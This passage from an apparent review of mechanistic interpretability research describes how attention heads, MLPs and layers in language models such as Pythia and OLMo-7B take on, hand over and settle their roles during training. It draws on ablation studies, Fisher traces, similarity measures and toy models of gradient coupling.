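Changes in a component's gain Fisher closely follow changes in its own ablation effect, with a median correlation of 0.97. The correlation drops to 0.12 against the median ablation curve of all components, so the gain Fisher measures something specific to each component.

The agreement between ablation and the gain Fisher is weaker evidence of a link between the loss landscape and a component's role, because the two measurements are so alike. Ablation scales the component's output to zero, and the gain Fisher measures the effect of scaling it slightly up or down. Their agreement mainly shows that the effect of a small change in scale predicts the effect of ablation.

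The large-temperature count is a more independent test because it depends on how many directions in the component's weights matter. Changes in the count correlate at 0.40 with the component's own ablation effect and at 0.13 with the median curve. This supports separate schedules, since a trend common to all components would correlate about equally with both.

The count works much less well for components in the bracket circuit. The correlation is 0.47 for the 118 components outside the circuit and only 0.09 for the 26 inside it. The gap appears within heads and within MLPs, so it isn't just a difference between the two types.

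Ji and colleagues explain this by saying that a circuit component grows in importance as its main directions, already steep enough to count, become steeper. Suppose $s\mu$ for one direction rises from 100 to 200. The direction then adds twice as much to the Fisher trace, but its contribution to the count rises only from 0.495 to 0.498. A component can therefore become much more important while its count hardly changes.

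Ji and colleagues calculated the figure of 0.09 after adjusting for the Fisher trace, so it describes only what the count adds to the trace. The two curves may still look related. But a researcher who relied on the count could miss the period when an established part of a circuit gains influence.

### How local is a component's curve?

When Ji and colleagues swapped weights between checkpoints, about four fifths of the change in a component's Fisher trace came from outside the component. The component's own weights pushed the trace in the direction it actually moved in only 49% of cases, about what chance would give. The weights before the component and the rest of the network each did so in about two thirds of cases.

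A head's trace changes mostly because later layers start to use its output differently, while an MLP's trace changes because it receives different input. For a typical head, the later weights accounted for 50% of a change and the earlier weights for 24%. For a typical MLP, the earlier weights accounted for 92% and the later weights for 6%.

The late rise in the Fisher trace is the most striking case. From step 8,000 onwards, the earlier weights accounted for slightly more than the whole rise in a typical component. Changes to the component's own weights alone would have lowered its trace.

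The Fisher trace is therefore measured on one component, but its value also depends on the rest of the model. Ablation has a similar limit, because the damage from removing a component depends on how later layers respond to the loss of its output.

These outside causes may also help explain the shared trend. Layer 0 feeds into all 135 components in later layers, so a change in its weights alone could make many of their curves turn together. Strong correlation between component curves is therefore weak evidence that the components themselves are changing together.

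### Eight heads that cover for one another

The eight layer-0 heads show how following heads one at a time can go wrong. Ji and colleagues compared the drop in the bracket score from removing all eight together with the sum of the drops from removing each one alone. They also summed the absolute values of the single effects, to rule out cancellation between harmful and helpful removals.

| Step | All eight removed together | Sum of single removals | Sum without signs |
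|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | −0.15 | −0.27 | 0.39 |
| 8,000 | 1.38 | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| 27,000 | 2.38 | −0.06 | 0.61 |
| 32,000 | 2.80 | 0.08 | 0.46 |
| 64,000 | 2.79 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 143,000 | 1.56 | 1.33 | 1.33 |

At step 32,000, removing all the heads eliminates most of the model's score of about 3.5, but removing any one of them has little effect because the others seem to compensate. By the end of training, the individual effects add up to nearly the joint effect, so the heads compensate for one another less. The model's score is about the same at both checkpoints, so the heads reorganised without any lasting change in performance on the task.

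Like the LLC, the Fisher traces of single heads can't show how important the heads are as a group. Changes in the sum of the eight traces correlate at 0.71 with changes in the summed effects of removing single heads, but at only 0.03 with changes in the joint effect of removing the heads together. The summed trace is lowest at step 6,000, while the joint effect peaks around step 15,000.

It is less clear how much the heads contribute to bracket matching. At the end of training, on a separate set of bracket strings, setting all eight heads' outputs to zero lowered the score by 1.78, but replacing them with their average at each position lowered it by only 0.14. Most of what the group contributes is therefore the same for every string. Later layers may rely on this constant output without getting much information about the brackets from it.

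Ji and colleagues also tried to measure how pairs of components interact, by testing how much changing one component alters the model's response to changing the other. Over training, this measure weakly tracked the part of the effect of ablating both components together that their separate effects don't explain. The median correlation was between 0.14 and 0.16 for pairs in the circuit on three new sets of strings, and about 0.05 for control pairs. The measure detects some real interaction, but not enough to date when two components begin to work together.

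### Roles that pass from one head to another

The clearest signs of separate schedules come from heads in the same layer that matter at different points in training. Ji and colleagues removed three layer-7 heads, one at a time, and tested the model on strings with two kinds of brackets. A positive number means removing the head lowered the score.

| Step | L7H4 | L7H5 | L7H2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.28 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
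| 3,000 | −0.14 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| 5,000 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| 32,000 | −0.24 | −0.08 | 0.12 |
| 143,000 | −0.05 | −0.03 | 0.22 |

At step 1,000, L7H4 is the only one of the three heads that helps. By step 3,000, the model does better without it, while L7H5 and L7H2 have become useful. Only L7H2 still helps at the end. The three heads clearly don't follow the same schedule, though the exact timings are not very reliable because the effects are small and L7H4's effect changes sign more than once.

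Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) found a similar handover when they studied grammar in the same model in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*. They tested whether the model chooses "is" after "The key to the cabinet" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet", and counted a pair as correct only if the model got both sentences right. Accuracy was below 2% at step 512 and 99% at step 2,000, then stayed high.

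The heads responsible for this ability kept changing during training. Early on, L15H7 and L15H2 carried nearly all the information about whether the subject was singular or plural. By step 18,000, L13H7 had become the most important head, and it remained so until the end of training. Yao and colleagues checked this by replacing each head's output with its average, and by swapping in its output from the other sentence of the pair.

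The circuit's neurons were more stable than its heads. All 21 of its neurons at the subject's position at step 18,000 were already among the 42 there at step 8,000. As L13H7 took over, many neurons gradually switched from feeding L15H7 to feeding L13H7. The heads and neurons therefore changed together in this case, long after the model's behaviour had settled. A stage boundary based on accuracy would fall near step 2,000 and miss this change.

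L13H7 also appears in the bracket study as one of seven control components that Ji and colleagues picked at random from outside the circuit. They measured its Fisher trace on brackets, so the curve may not show when the head took over subject–verb agreement. A head that does several jobs may have a different schedule for each.

Attention patterns in Pythia-1B also suggest that layers develop on separate schedules. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) tracked attention sinks, which are heads that attend mostly to the first token whatever the text is. There were none at step 512. By step 3,000, a few had appeared in several middle and late layers. Layer 4 had none at that point, but seven of its eight heads were sinks by step 10,000. Layers 0 to 3 never developed any. The checkpoints are far apart, but the difference between layers is too large for the checkpoint spacing to explain.

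In Pythia-1B and two other models with about a billion active weights, Xu also compared the induction heads present when the circuit first formed with those present at the end of training. In each model, only about a third of the heads found at either time were found at both. So even when the circuit forms early, some of its final heads may become induction heads later.

### How much depends on the text

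At the end of training, components with higher LLC estimates on bracket strings tended to have larger ablation effects (rank correlation 0.64). For this comparison, Ji and colleagues used a different sampler that stayed close to the checkpoint. On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16. Among attention heads alone, it was slightly negative.

The natural text contained only 177 scored positions, against 5,493 in the bracket strings, and Ji and colleagues hadn't identified the circuit on natural text. Removing the stack directions lowered accuracy on natural text from 83.6% to 58.2%, so some of the same components do seem to matter there. But the model can also use cues that random bracket strings lack, such as the words around a bracket.

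When Ji and colleagues moved all the weights by the same absolute amount, instead of scaling the move to the weights' typical size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on bracket strings and 0.56 on natural text. The LLC estimates therefore give some information about a component's importance on natural text, but how well they match it depends heavily on how the moves are scaled, which the theory doesn't specify.

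The main results over training were not an accident of the first sample, because they held up on a second set of bracket strings, where the Fisher traces followed almost exactly the same course. The second sample doesn't show whether the same components would keep the same schedules on ordinary text or in another training run.

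## When do heads and layers of larger models take on their roles?

In models with up to 7 billion weights, heads take on their roles at very different times, and many of them later lose those roles to other heads. Layers near the input tend to settle before later ones, though heads in the middle layers may specialise sooner. This evidence comes from where heads attend, how much the model depends on them, and how closely a layer's output resembles its output at the end of training, rather than from learning coefficients or the Fisher trace.

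These measurements don't all date the same thing. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) remarks that the idea of a network training "bottom up" is intuitive but needs a proper definition. A component can develop first in at least three senses:

- It starts to change first, meaning that its weights or behaviour move away from their random starting point before those of other components.
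- It becomes useful first, meaning that the model's predictions depend on it sooner.
- It reaches its final state first, meaning that it comes to resemble its end-of-training version sooner and then stays that way.

The first component to help with a task may not keep helping. In Pythia-1B, L7H4 was the first of three layer-7 heads to help with bracket matching, but by step 3,000 the model did better without it.

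### A role can outlast the head that fills it

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues gave an early account of how circuits change as ordinary language models train. They searched for circuits at all 154 checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. In one of their four tasks, the model has to complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They used gradients to estimate how much each connection between components mattered, then looked for the smallest set that kept at least 80% of the model's performance.

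The circuit for this task works in three steps:

1. Induction heads, helped in most of the models by duplicate-token heads, detect that "John" has appeared before.
2. S-inhibition heads use this information to steer the next heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads attend to "Mary" and copy it, while copy-suppression heads lower the probability of the repeated name.

Name-mover heads appeared after 2 to 8 billion tokens (roughly steps 1,000 to 4,000) in models of different sizes. The models learned the task at about the same time or just afterwards.

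Individual heads did not always keep their roles. In Pythia-160M, L4H6 became a name-mover head around step 2,000 and abruptly stopped being one around step 14,000. The successor heads also changed. These heads recognise an item in a sequence, such as "Thursday", and make the next item more likely. L5H9 was the main one for most of training, but it lost this behaviour near the end, just as L11H0 showed more of it. The model's performance on the tasks that use these heads stayed about the same.

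Tigges and colleagues used path patching on models with 160 million to 2.8 billion weights to find out whether the algorithm had changed along with the heads. For each step of the circuit, they disabled the heads with the relevant role and divided the resulting damage by the damage from disabling every component that could affect the same point. Once the circuit had formed, these ratios stayed fairly stable, generally above 50%, and above 70% for the name-mover and copy-suppression heads. So the algorithm seems to persist while the heads that carry it out change.

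The researchers chose the heads for each role again at every checkpoint, so this test tracks roles rather than particular heads. With a ratio of 50%, another mechanism that the test doesn't describe could also be involved. Tigges and colleagues warn that the results may differ on harder tasks, which allow more solutions.

Yao and colleagues later found a similar replacement in Pythia-1B's circuit for subject–verb agreement.

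### Two heads that help with ambiguous words

The word "lamb" means food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) studied how Pythia models learn to tell such meanings apart. They used 504 pairs of sentences that share an ambiguous noun. For each pair, they measured the distance between the model's two vectors for the noun, then tested how well these distances predicted people's ratings of how related the meanings are.

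The score is $R^2$, the share of the variation in the ratings that the distances explain. At the end of training, it was 0.15 for the model with 14 million weights and 0.52 for the one with 410 million, compared with 0.64 for agreement between people. The researchers followed individual heads in these two models, using all 154 checkpoints of the smaller model and 20 of the larger.

The 14-million-weight model has only 24 heads. Around steps 1,000 to 2,000, at about the time the score rose, two of them, L3H1 and L3H2 (counting from one here), began to attend strongly from the noun to the word that disambiguates it. To test whether these heads mattered, Rivière and Trott set both heads' query and key weights to zero at each checkpoint, which stopped the heads from selecting tokens by content. Disabling L3H1 lowered the score earlier in training than disabling L3H2 did, and disabling both lowered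 it more consistently throughout.

Rivière and Trott call this "passing the baton" and describe the idea as preliminary. The two heads don't do quite the same job, which is one reason for caution. In "friendly sort of lamb", L3H1 still attends to "friendly", but L3H2 attends mainly to "of", much as a previous-token head would. The researchers tested ablation only on the original sentences, where the disambiguating word always comes just before the noun. L3H2 may therefore have taken over from L3H1 only when that word is next to the noun.

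The larger model has heads that attend to the disambiguating word more reliably, even when it is further away or is a verb instead of an adjective. But ablating six of these heads lowered the score only about one-thirtieth as much as ablating the two heads in the small model. By the end of training, ablating them did no more damage than ablating control heads in the same layers. The larger model has 384 heads, so others probably do overlapping work, which could hide a handover.

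### Induction heads that become function-vector heads

Heads can also change roles. Suppose a prompt gives ten examples of words with their opposites, then asks for the opposite of another word. Some heads output a function vector, which represents the task itself. Adding this vector to the model's computation can make the model perform the task even when the prompt contains no useful examples.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these function-vector (FV) heads with induction heads in seven Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, at eight checkpoints. They scored each head's FV behaviour in three steps:

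1. Average the head's output over many prompts for one task.
2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that the prompt no longer demonstrates the task.
3. Replace the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the average from step 1, and measure how much this favours the correct answer.

They averaged the result over 37 tasks and treated the top 2% of heads as FV heads. To find induction heads, they measured attention on repeated random tokens, as other researchers had.

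Induction heads and FV heads developed at different times in every model. Induction scores rose sharply around step 1,000, then levelled off or fell slightly. FV scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising gradually until the end of training. FV heads also tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

Many FV heads started out as induction heads. Early in training, their induction scores were about as high as those of heads that remained induction heads, but these scores fell as their FV scores rose. Such a head starts to change by about step 1,000, begins to take on its final role around step 16,000, and is still changing when training ends, so the date of its development depends heavily on how development is defined.

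Yin and Steinhardt found no induction heads that had started out as FV heads. Timing partly explains this asymmetry. FV scores were low before step 16,000, so only a head that became an induction head after that could have been an FV head first. Some heads probably did become induction heads that late, because Xu found that most of the final induction heads in Pythia-1B were not among those present when the circuit first formed.

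Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction is a stepping stone to the function vector (FV) mechanism. It can't be the only route, because some FV heads had low induction scores throughout training. Another possibility is that FV heads serve several functions, and their induction scores fall as they attend to more kinds of pattern. But removing FV heads with low induction scores still hurt performance a lot, which is hard to explain if the FV mechanism relies on induction within the same head. Removing induction heads during training would be a better test, because it would show whether FV heads can form without them.

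Which type of head is more useful depends on the task. In fully trained models, removing FV heads greatly lowered accuracy on tasks with ten examples, even with the strongest induction heads left in place. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads but keeping FV heads lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads. But on Olsson and colleagues' in-context learning score, removing induction heads did more harm than removing FV heads, except in the smaller models.

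These ablations were done at the end of training, so they don't show when the model came to depend on its FV heads. Accuracy on the example-based tasks began to improve when induction heads appeared and then rose gradually through the rest of training, so it doesn't show when the FV heads began to develop either.

### Four roles in a 7-billion-weight model

The studies above start from a known behaviour and look for heads that show it. Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Time Course MechInterp*, instead sorted all 1,024 heads and 32 MLPs in OLMo-7B's 32 layers by how widely the model used each one to recall facts. They used 40 checkpoints, one every 5,000 steps up to step 200,000, and the final model from about step 652,000.

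Their test sentences stated 160 facts, such as the capital of Canada or the author of a book. For each token, they traced the computation backwards from the output and kept only the connections that contributed more than a set amount. They then gave each component the broadest role that it qualified for:

| Role | Where the component contributes |
|---|---|
| General | Tokens throughout the sentences |
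| Entity | Tokens of the subject and the answer |
| Relation-answer | Answers for one kind of fact, such as capitals |
| Fact-answer | The answer to a single fact |

To qualify for a role, a head had to contribute to more than 10% of the relevant tokens on average. The researchers labelled a component "deactivated" if it had none of these roles. A deactivated component contributed little to recalling these facts, but it may have had other functions.

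The number of heads with a role grew from 113 to 423. General heads increased from 94 to 233, relation-answer heads from 8 to 78, and fact-answer heads from 11 to 99. The share of active heads that were general fell from 83% at first to 55% at the end.

The number of specialised heads grew mainly because many previously deactivated heads took on specialised roles. Few general heads became specialists. From one checkpoint to the next, 95% of general heads stayed general and only 4% became relation-answer heads, while 11% of relation-answer heads became general.

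Fact-answer heads changed the most. Only 48% kept their role until the next checkpoint, while 29% became deactivated and 21% became relation-answer heads. At these rates, half of the fact-answer heads would lose their role within 5,000 steps, compared with about 65,000 steps for half of the general heads.

The definitions probably explain part of this difference. A general role depends on an average over all 160 facts, so small fluctuations tend to cancel out. A fact-answer role can depend on whether a head contributes to a single token, so a slight change near the cutoff can add or remove the role. Hakimi and colleagues also report that the fact-answer heads in the final model overlapped by only 20% with those in the previous checkpoint, about 450,000 steps earlier. With a gap that long, the low overlap doesn't show that the heads changed quickly.

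The MLPs were more stable than the heads, and most stayed general. Many shifted to relation-answer roles around steps 35,000 to 40,000, about when the model's accuracy passed 80%. Hakimi and colleagues caution that the comparison isn't entirely fair, because they used a much higher cutoff for MLPs and because a large component made up of many neurons is more likely to look general than a single head.

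Heads in layers 10 to 18 also switched roles less often than heads in earlier or later layers. This doesn't fit a simple bottom-up order, in which the earliest layers should be the most stable. However, the first checkpoint comes after 20 billion tokens, well past the point where induction heads form in Pythia, so the study provides little evidence about which heads took on their first roles soonest.

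### Do layers settle from the bottom up?

The claim that layers settle from the bottom up comes from work on image classifiers. Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, introduced a way to compare two layers, or the same layer at two points in training:

1. Record how every neuron in each layer responds to the same set of images.
2. For each layer, keep only the main directions of variation, enough to explain 99% of the variance.
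3. Find the combinations of directions that correlate best between the layers, and average the correlations.

In two kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small labelled images, layers closer to the input generally reached their final form earlier. The very top layers did not fit this order.

Raghu and colleagues also froze the layers one by one during training, from the bottom up. This saved computation and improved accuracy on new images. The result is useful evidence because the experiment changed the training itself. If the lower layers had still needed to learn something important, freezing them should have made the network worse.

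Diehl Martinez, Lesci and Buttery (2024), in *Tending Towards Stability*, found the same order in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They compared what each layer's heads and MLP add to the residual stream during training with what they add at the end. If $A_t$ holds these outputs at step $t$, after subtracting their averages, and $A_T$ holds the final ones, the similarity is

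$$\frac{\lVert A_t^\top A_T\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A_t^\top A_t\rVert_F\,\lVert A_T^\top A_T\rVert_F}.$$

The similarity score equals 1 if the two sets of outputs are the same apart from a rotation and a change of scale. In models of every size, earlier layers approached 1 faster than later ones. Larger models also settled sooner. After 20% of training, the average similarity in the largest model was about 0.8 for MLPs and 0.7 for attention, compared with about 0.5 in the two smallest. Diehl Martinez and colleagues describe nearly all layers of the larger models as stable by then, but averages of 0.7 and 0.8 leave room for a fair amount of change.

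Comparing layers' outputs favours the bottom-up order to some extent, because changes in earlier layers usually alter a layer's output, and the first layers have the fewest layers before them. A later layer's output can settle sooner than an earlier one's only if the later layer compensates for changes in its input. The top layers of an image classifier may do this because the labels directly constrain their outputs.

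A stricter comparison found much less settling. Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, built a dictionary for each layer out of the model's own vectors. They tried to reconstruct each new vector as a weighted sum of a few vectors already in the dictionary. If the error was too large, they added the new vector, labelled with the text and token that it came from. Two checkpoints are similar if their dictionaries contain many of the same labels:

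$$\frac{\text{labels in both dictionaries}}{\text{labels in either dictionary}}.$$

They applied this every 10,000 steps to Pythia models with 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Only the first two layers settled, and their similarity to the final checkpoint reached 1 during the last third of training. The other layers were still changing at the last checkpoint before the end, when each successive layer was less similar to its final version.

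The two Pythia studies agree on the order but not on how much of the network settles. One reason is that the dictionary score is stricter. If two dictionaries of equal size share 80% of their labels, the score is only 0.67. A small change can also lead to others, because each vector added to a dictionary affects which ones the method adds later. The models differ too. Leask and colleagues studied only models with up to 410 million weights, and Diehl Martinez and colleagues had found that smaller models settle more slowly. The dictionary result therefore doesn't rule out early settling in a model with billions of weights.

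### Middle layers change most and may specialise soonest

A layer may settle early simply because it has little to change. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) measured how the vectors in each layer of Pythia-410M changed between step 1 and the end of training. One of their measures, prompt entropy, describes how many directions the vectors for a single text spread over, much like the logarithm of the effective rank. Another, curvature, describes how sharply the path through successive token vectors turns.

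The middle layers changed the most. Their entropy fell steadily during training, so the vectors for each text occupied fewer directions, and the paths between those vectors became smoother. The earliest layers changed very little after the initial phase, which agrees with the idea that early layers settle first.

These measures can miss a layer reorganising what it represents, because very different sets of vectors can have the same entropy. Skean and colleagues also found that the drop in entropy in the middle of the network appears mainly when a layer's output is added to the residual stream, so the drop partly reflects the accumulated stream, not just the layer at that depth.

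The 2026 study of Pythia-1.4B is closer to measuring when layers start to change. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* derives the form that weights should take early in training, in a transformer that has attention but no MLPs and starts from very small weights. After $s$ steps with learning rate $\eta$, the main terms grow as follows:

- the weights that turn the final vectors into predictions grow in proportion to $s\eta$;
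- the value weights grow roughly in proportion to $(s\eta)^2$;
- the query and key weights grow roughly in proportion to $(s\eta)^4$.

While $s\eta$ is well below 1, the query and key weights therefore lag far behind the others. According to this theory, different kinds of weights start to grow at different times, but layers at different depths start out alike because the formulas are the same for every layer.

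Pythia-1.4B is more complicated than the model in the theory. The researchers compared the token associations in its attention weights with those the theory predicts from word statistics. Early in training, the two matched well in every layer except the first. The weights soon drifted from the predicted pattern, starting in the earlier layers.

A comparison of individual heads in layers 2, 13 and 24 gives a different order. Heads in layer 2 took longer to acquire the predicted associations, which are the common starting pattern. Heads in layer 13 diverged from one another faster than those in the other two layers, which the paper interprets as faster specialisation.

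This comparison covers only three of the 24 layers, so it can't show exactly where specialisation begins. A difference between heads also doesn't show what they do or whether the model needs them. As with comparisons of outputs, changes in earlier layers can also affect the result.

Layers may start to specialise before the layers below them have settled. *Learning Less Is More* (2026) argues that heads in the upper half of a model can learn to match features that later move or disappear, and that this harms training. To test this, the researchers cut the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key weights to a quarter early in training. They restored it once heads in the lower half paid enough attention to earlier occurrences of the current token. If the argument is right, upper layers that start to specialise early can still settle late, because they have to adjust as the features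 below them change.

### Different rates, but few clear boundaries

None of these studies divides each component's development into stages with a fixed rule, as Hoogland and colleagues did for the small model as a whole. Most of them report gradual change or roughly dated shifts:

| Study | Sense of "first" | Pattern over training |
|---|---|---|
| Tigges and colleagues | Becoming useful | Heads gain and lose roles, sometimes abruptly |
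| Rivière and Trott | Starting to change; becoming useful | Performance shifts near steps 1,000 and 2,000; two heads matter at different times |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Starting to change; becoming useful | Sharp rise in induction, gradual rise in FV scores |
| Hakimi and colleagues | Becoming useful; reaching the final state | More heads take part; roles turn over at different rates |
| Raghu and colleagues | Reaching the final state | Lower layers settle faster, apart from the top layers |
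| Diehl Martinez and colleagues | Reaching the final state | Earlier layers settle faster |
| Leask and colleagues | Reaching the final state | Only the first two layers settle |
| Skean and colleagues | Amount of change; reaching the final state | Early layers stabilise quickly, middle layers change most |
| *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* | Starting to change | Heads diverge at different rates in three layers |

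Layers can settle at different steps even if their development has no boundaries between stages. Suppose that a layer's similarity to its final state is $1 - e^{-t/\tau}$ at step $t$, where a larger $\tau$ means slower change. A layer with $\tau = 10{,}000$ passes a similarity of 0.8 at about step 16,000, and one with $\tau = 40{,}000$ passes it at about step 64,000. Both start changing at step 0 and slow down smoothly, so neither has a turning point, and a threshold other than 0.8 would give different settling dates.

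The evidence for sharp changes is better for heads, but the spacing of Pythia's checkpoints may make some of these changes look closer together than they were. The only checkpoints in the relevant early period are at steps 512, 1,000 and 2,000. Induction scores, attention to disambiguating words and name-mover behaviour could change hundreds of steps apart and still appear to change together.

L4H6 changes suddenly around step 14,000, and the change is easier to date because later checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. It is the clearest case here of a boundary in a single component, and it would not show up in a curve of the model's performance.

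## What makes components develop together or apart?

Heads in larger models gain and lose roles at different training steps, but knowing those steps doesn't explain why they differ. One head may form late because it depends on another, because another already does most of what it would do, or because its own task takes longer to learn. To tell these causes apart, researchers have solved the equations of training for very simple models. They have also changed how language models train to see which roles then appear or disappear at different steps.

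### A component's gradient depends on the other components

At each step, the optimiser changes a weight according to its gradient, which is the slope of the loss when only that weight moves. This slope depends on the current values of all the other weights. Two toy losses, each with weights $u$ and $v$, show the two main kinds of coupling:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1-uv)^2 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}(1-u-v)^2.$$

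In the first, $v$ multiplies $u$, much as a later component acts on the output of an earlier one. Training changes $u$ at the rate $v(1-uv)$, so $u$ stays fixed while $v$ is zero. If both weights start small and positive, they grow slowly at first, and then each one's growth speeds up the other's.

In the second, the contributions of $u$ and $v$ add up, like those of two heads in the same layer. Both weights change at the rate $1-u-v$, which is the remaining error. When one grows, it leaves less error for the other to reduce. Because their rates are equal, weights that start equal stay equal.

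Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Focus and Dilution*, work out the first kind of coupling for a one-layer transformer. It learns to predict sequences in which the next token depends only on the current one. Let $M$ be the product of the embedding matrix, which turns tokens into vectors, and the output matrix, which turns vectors into predictions. The gradient for the matrix $\Phi$ of attention scores is

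$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \Phi} = -\sum_i \pi_i\, e_i\,(P_i - \hat{P}_i)\,M^\top\,\text{Var}(A_i).$$

Here $\pi_i$ is the frequency of token $i$, $e_i$ selects the row for that token, $P_i - \hat{P}_i$ is the error in the model's predictions after it, and $\text{Var}(A_i)$ describes how widely attention from that token is spread. If $M$ is zero, the whole gradient is zero, because attending to different tokens can't improve the predictions when the embeddings and output weights carry no information about what comes next.

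The delay can be very long if all the weights start small. If their typical size is $\epsilon$, the embedding and output weights initially change at a rate of order $\epsilon$. The gradient for the query weights contains five small factors, so those weights initially change at a rate of order $\epsilon^5$. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, these rates are roughly $10^{-2}$ and $10^{-10}$, ignoring factors that depend on the sizes of the matrices.

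The embedding and output weights therefore grow first, until the model predicts each token according to its overall frequency. The attention weights then start to grow exponentially, at a rate proportional to the fourth power of the size the other two matrices have reached. The attention first focuses on the most frequent token. This focus changes the embeddings, which then weaken it. Chen and colleagues also saw these stages in models trained on Wikipedia articles and children's stories.

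### Training attention and output weights in phases

When all the weights train at once, the delay in attention could be harmless, and a different order might work just as well. *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (Han and Ghoshdastidar, 2026) tests this by training the two parts separately. The main task is to decide whether a string contains a target symbol, without being told which of 50 symbols is the target. The model has a single attention head. One set of weights determines how strongly the head attends to each symbol, and another turns the result into an answer.

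In ordinary joint training, the output weight for the target symbol first rose above the others. Attention then began to shift at around step 31, and the shift was nearly complete by step 127.

Han and Ghoshdastidar then trained one set of weights at a time while freezing the other. The table gives the average accuracy on new examples over 50 runs for three of their six tasks:

| Training plan | Find one symbol | Continue a repeated pair | Find both of two symbols |
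|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.94 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.16 | 0.75 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Output, attention, output | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

In the first two tasks, a single attention step was enough if an output step came first. Han and Ghoshdastidar also prove that the opposite order can't work for the one-symbol task. A model that starts with uniform attention and takes one attention step first always fails to learn some target symbol, however long the output weights train afterward. The attention gradient contains no useful information about the target until the output weights contain some.

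The second task is the closest to an induction circuit. Han and Ghoshdastidar built the previous-token step, half of the circuit, into the model, so it only had to learn the rest. Even then, attention could not usefully develop first.

The three-phase plan matched joint training on five of the six tasks. The exception was finding both of two symbols, where training only the attention did about as well. That model had four heads with random output weights, some of which may have favoured a target symbol by chance, giving the attention a useful gradient from the start. Language models also have many heads and random starting weights, so the strict order may apply mainly to small models.

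Some of this delay can occur within a single head. The output weights in this model combine a head's value weights with the layer that produces the answer, so the head's query and key weights may not develop until both its own value weights and later layers have developed.

### Heads that start together and separate later

Heads in the same layer don't need each other's output, but they can still affect each other's timing. The simplified attention model in *Specialization of softmax attention heads* shows how. Each input is a sequence of random vectors with $D$ dimensions. One of them also contains a signal, and the model has to pick it out. The signal is a mixture of fixed directions, called features:

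$$\hat{k} = \sum_f \theta_f\, k_f^*,$$

where the weights $\theta_f$ can differ between sequences. Each head has one trainable vector and attends most to the input that best matches it. The model then averages the heads' outputs.

Suppose there are two features. The first always has the same weight, while the second flips its sign at random. Two heads then develop as follows:

1. Both heads turn towards the first feature, which is the same in every sequence. The time this takes doesn't depend on $D$.
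2. The heads stay almost identical for a while. Moving them both towards the positive version of the second feature would help on half of the sequences and hurt on the other half.
3. Tiny random differences between the heads grow exponentially. Eventually, one head matches the positive version of the second feature and the other matches the negative version.

The second step is long because the differences start out so small. A random vector of length $\eta$ typically overlaps with any given direction by only about $\eta/\sqrt{D}$. If the overlap grows like $e^{ct}$, it reaches a noticeable size after a time of about

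$$t \approx \frac{1}{c}\log\frac{\sqrt{D}}{\eta}.$$

In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions, the heads began to learn the first feature at time 1 and separated at around time 10. They separated late because the differences between them took time to grow, not because either head depended on the other finishing something first.

With more features, the early growth rate $c$ is proportional to how much a feature's weight varies between sequences. The heads therefore learn strong features before weak ones, and equally strong features at the same time. If the signal averages to zero, the heads skip the first step and don't change until they begin to separate.

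The random starting weights determine which head takes which feature. When too many heads move to the same side of a feature, some later switch sides, which evens out the split. So a head can change roles after specialising even though the task hasn't changed.

### Heads that share a pattern and then divide the work

The heads in that model learn where to attend but not what to do with the result. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion, 2026) studies heads that learn both. In its main example, the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, divided into three groups of four positions, and some groups influence it more than others. A one-layer transformer with three heads can solve the task by using one head for each group.

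The heads develop this division of work during training. At $t = 60$, all three attended mainly to the most influential group. By $t = 300$, one head had moved to the second group, and by $t = 1000$, each head had its own group. Yüksel and colleagues call the first phase competitive and the second cooperative.

They explain the change with a simplified version of the task. At first, the heads share the strongest pattern, and each supplies an equal part of the output. Similarly, under the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(1-u-v)^2$, weights $u$ and $v$ that start equal stay equal. If the heads start within a small distance $\epsilon$ of a common state, they stay within $\epsilon e^{ct}$ of its path until at least $t = \log(1/\epsilon)/(2c)$. Smaller initial differences therefore keep the heads together for longer.

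When one head leaves the group, the others have to adjust:

1. The departing head's value weights start to change while it still attends to the old positions. This adds unwanted information to the model's output.
2. The other heads develop value weights of the opposite sign, which cancel most of the unwanted output.
3. As the departing head's attention moves to the new positions, the others no longer need to cancel its output. They also take over its share of the old pattern.

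Yüksel and colleagues also found these opposite value weights in a pared-down transformer trained on the original task. When one head changes roles, heads that keep their roles may still have to change their weights, so the curves of several heads could turn at once even though only one is learning something new.

### Which assumptions produce the gaps?

Changing the assumptions of these two models shows where the staggered timing comes from:

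| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| The heads start exactly identical | The model learns only the strongest pattern |
| All three patterns are equally strong | The model learns one pattern, then the other two together |
| The heads start with smaller weights | The heads take longer to separate |
| The signal averages to zero | The heads have no shared first phase |
| The model has too little training data | The model doesn't get to the weakest patterns |

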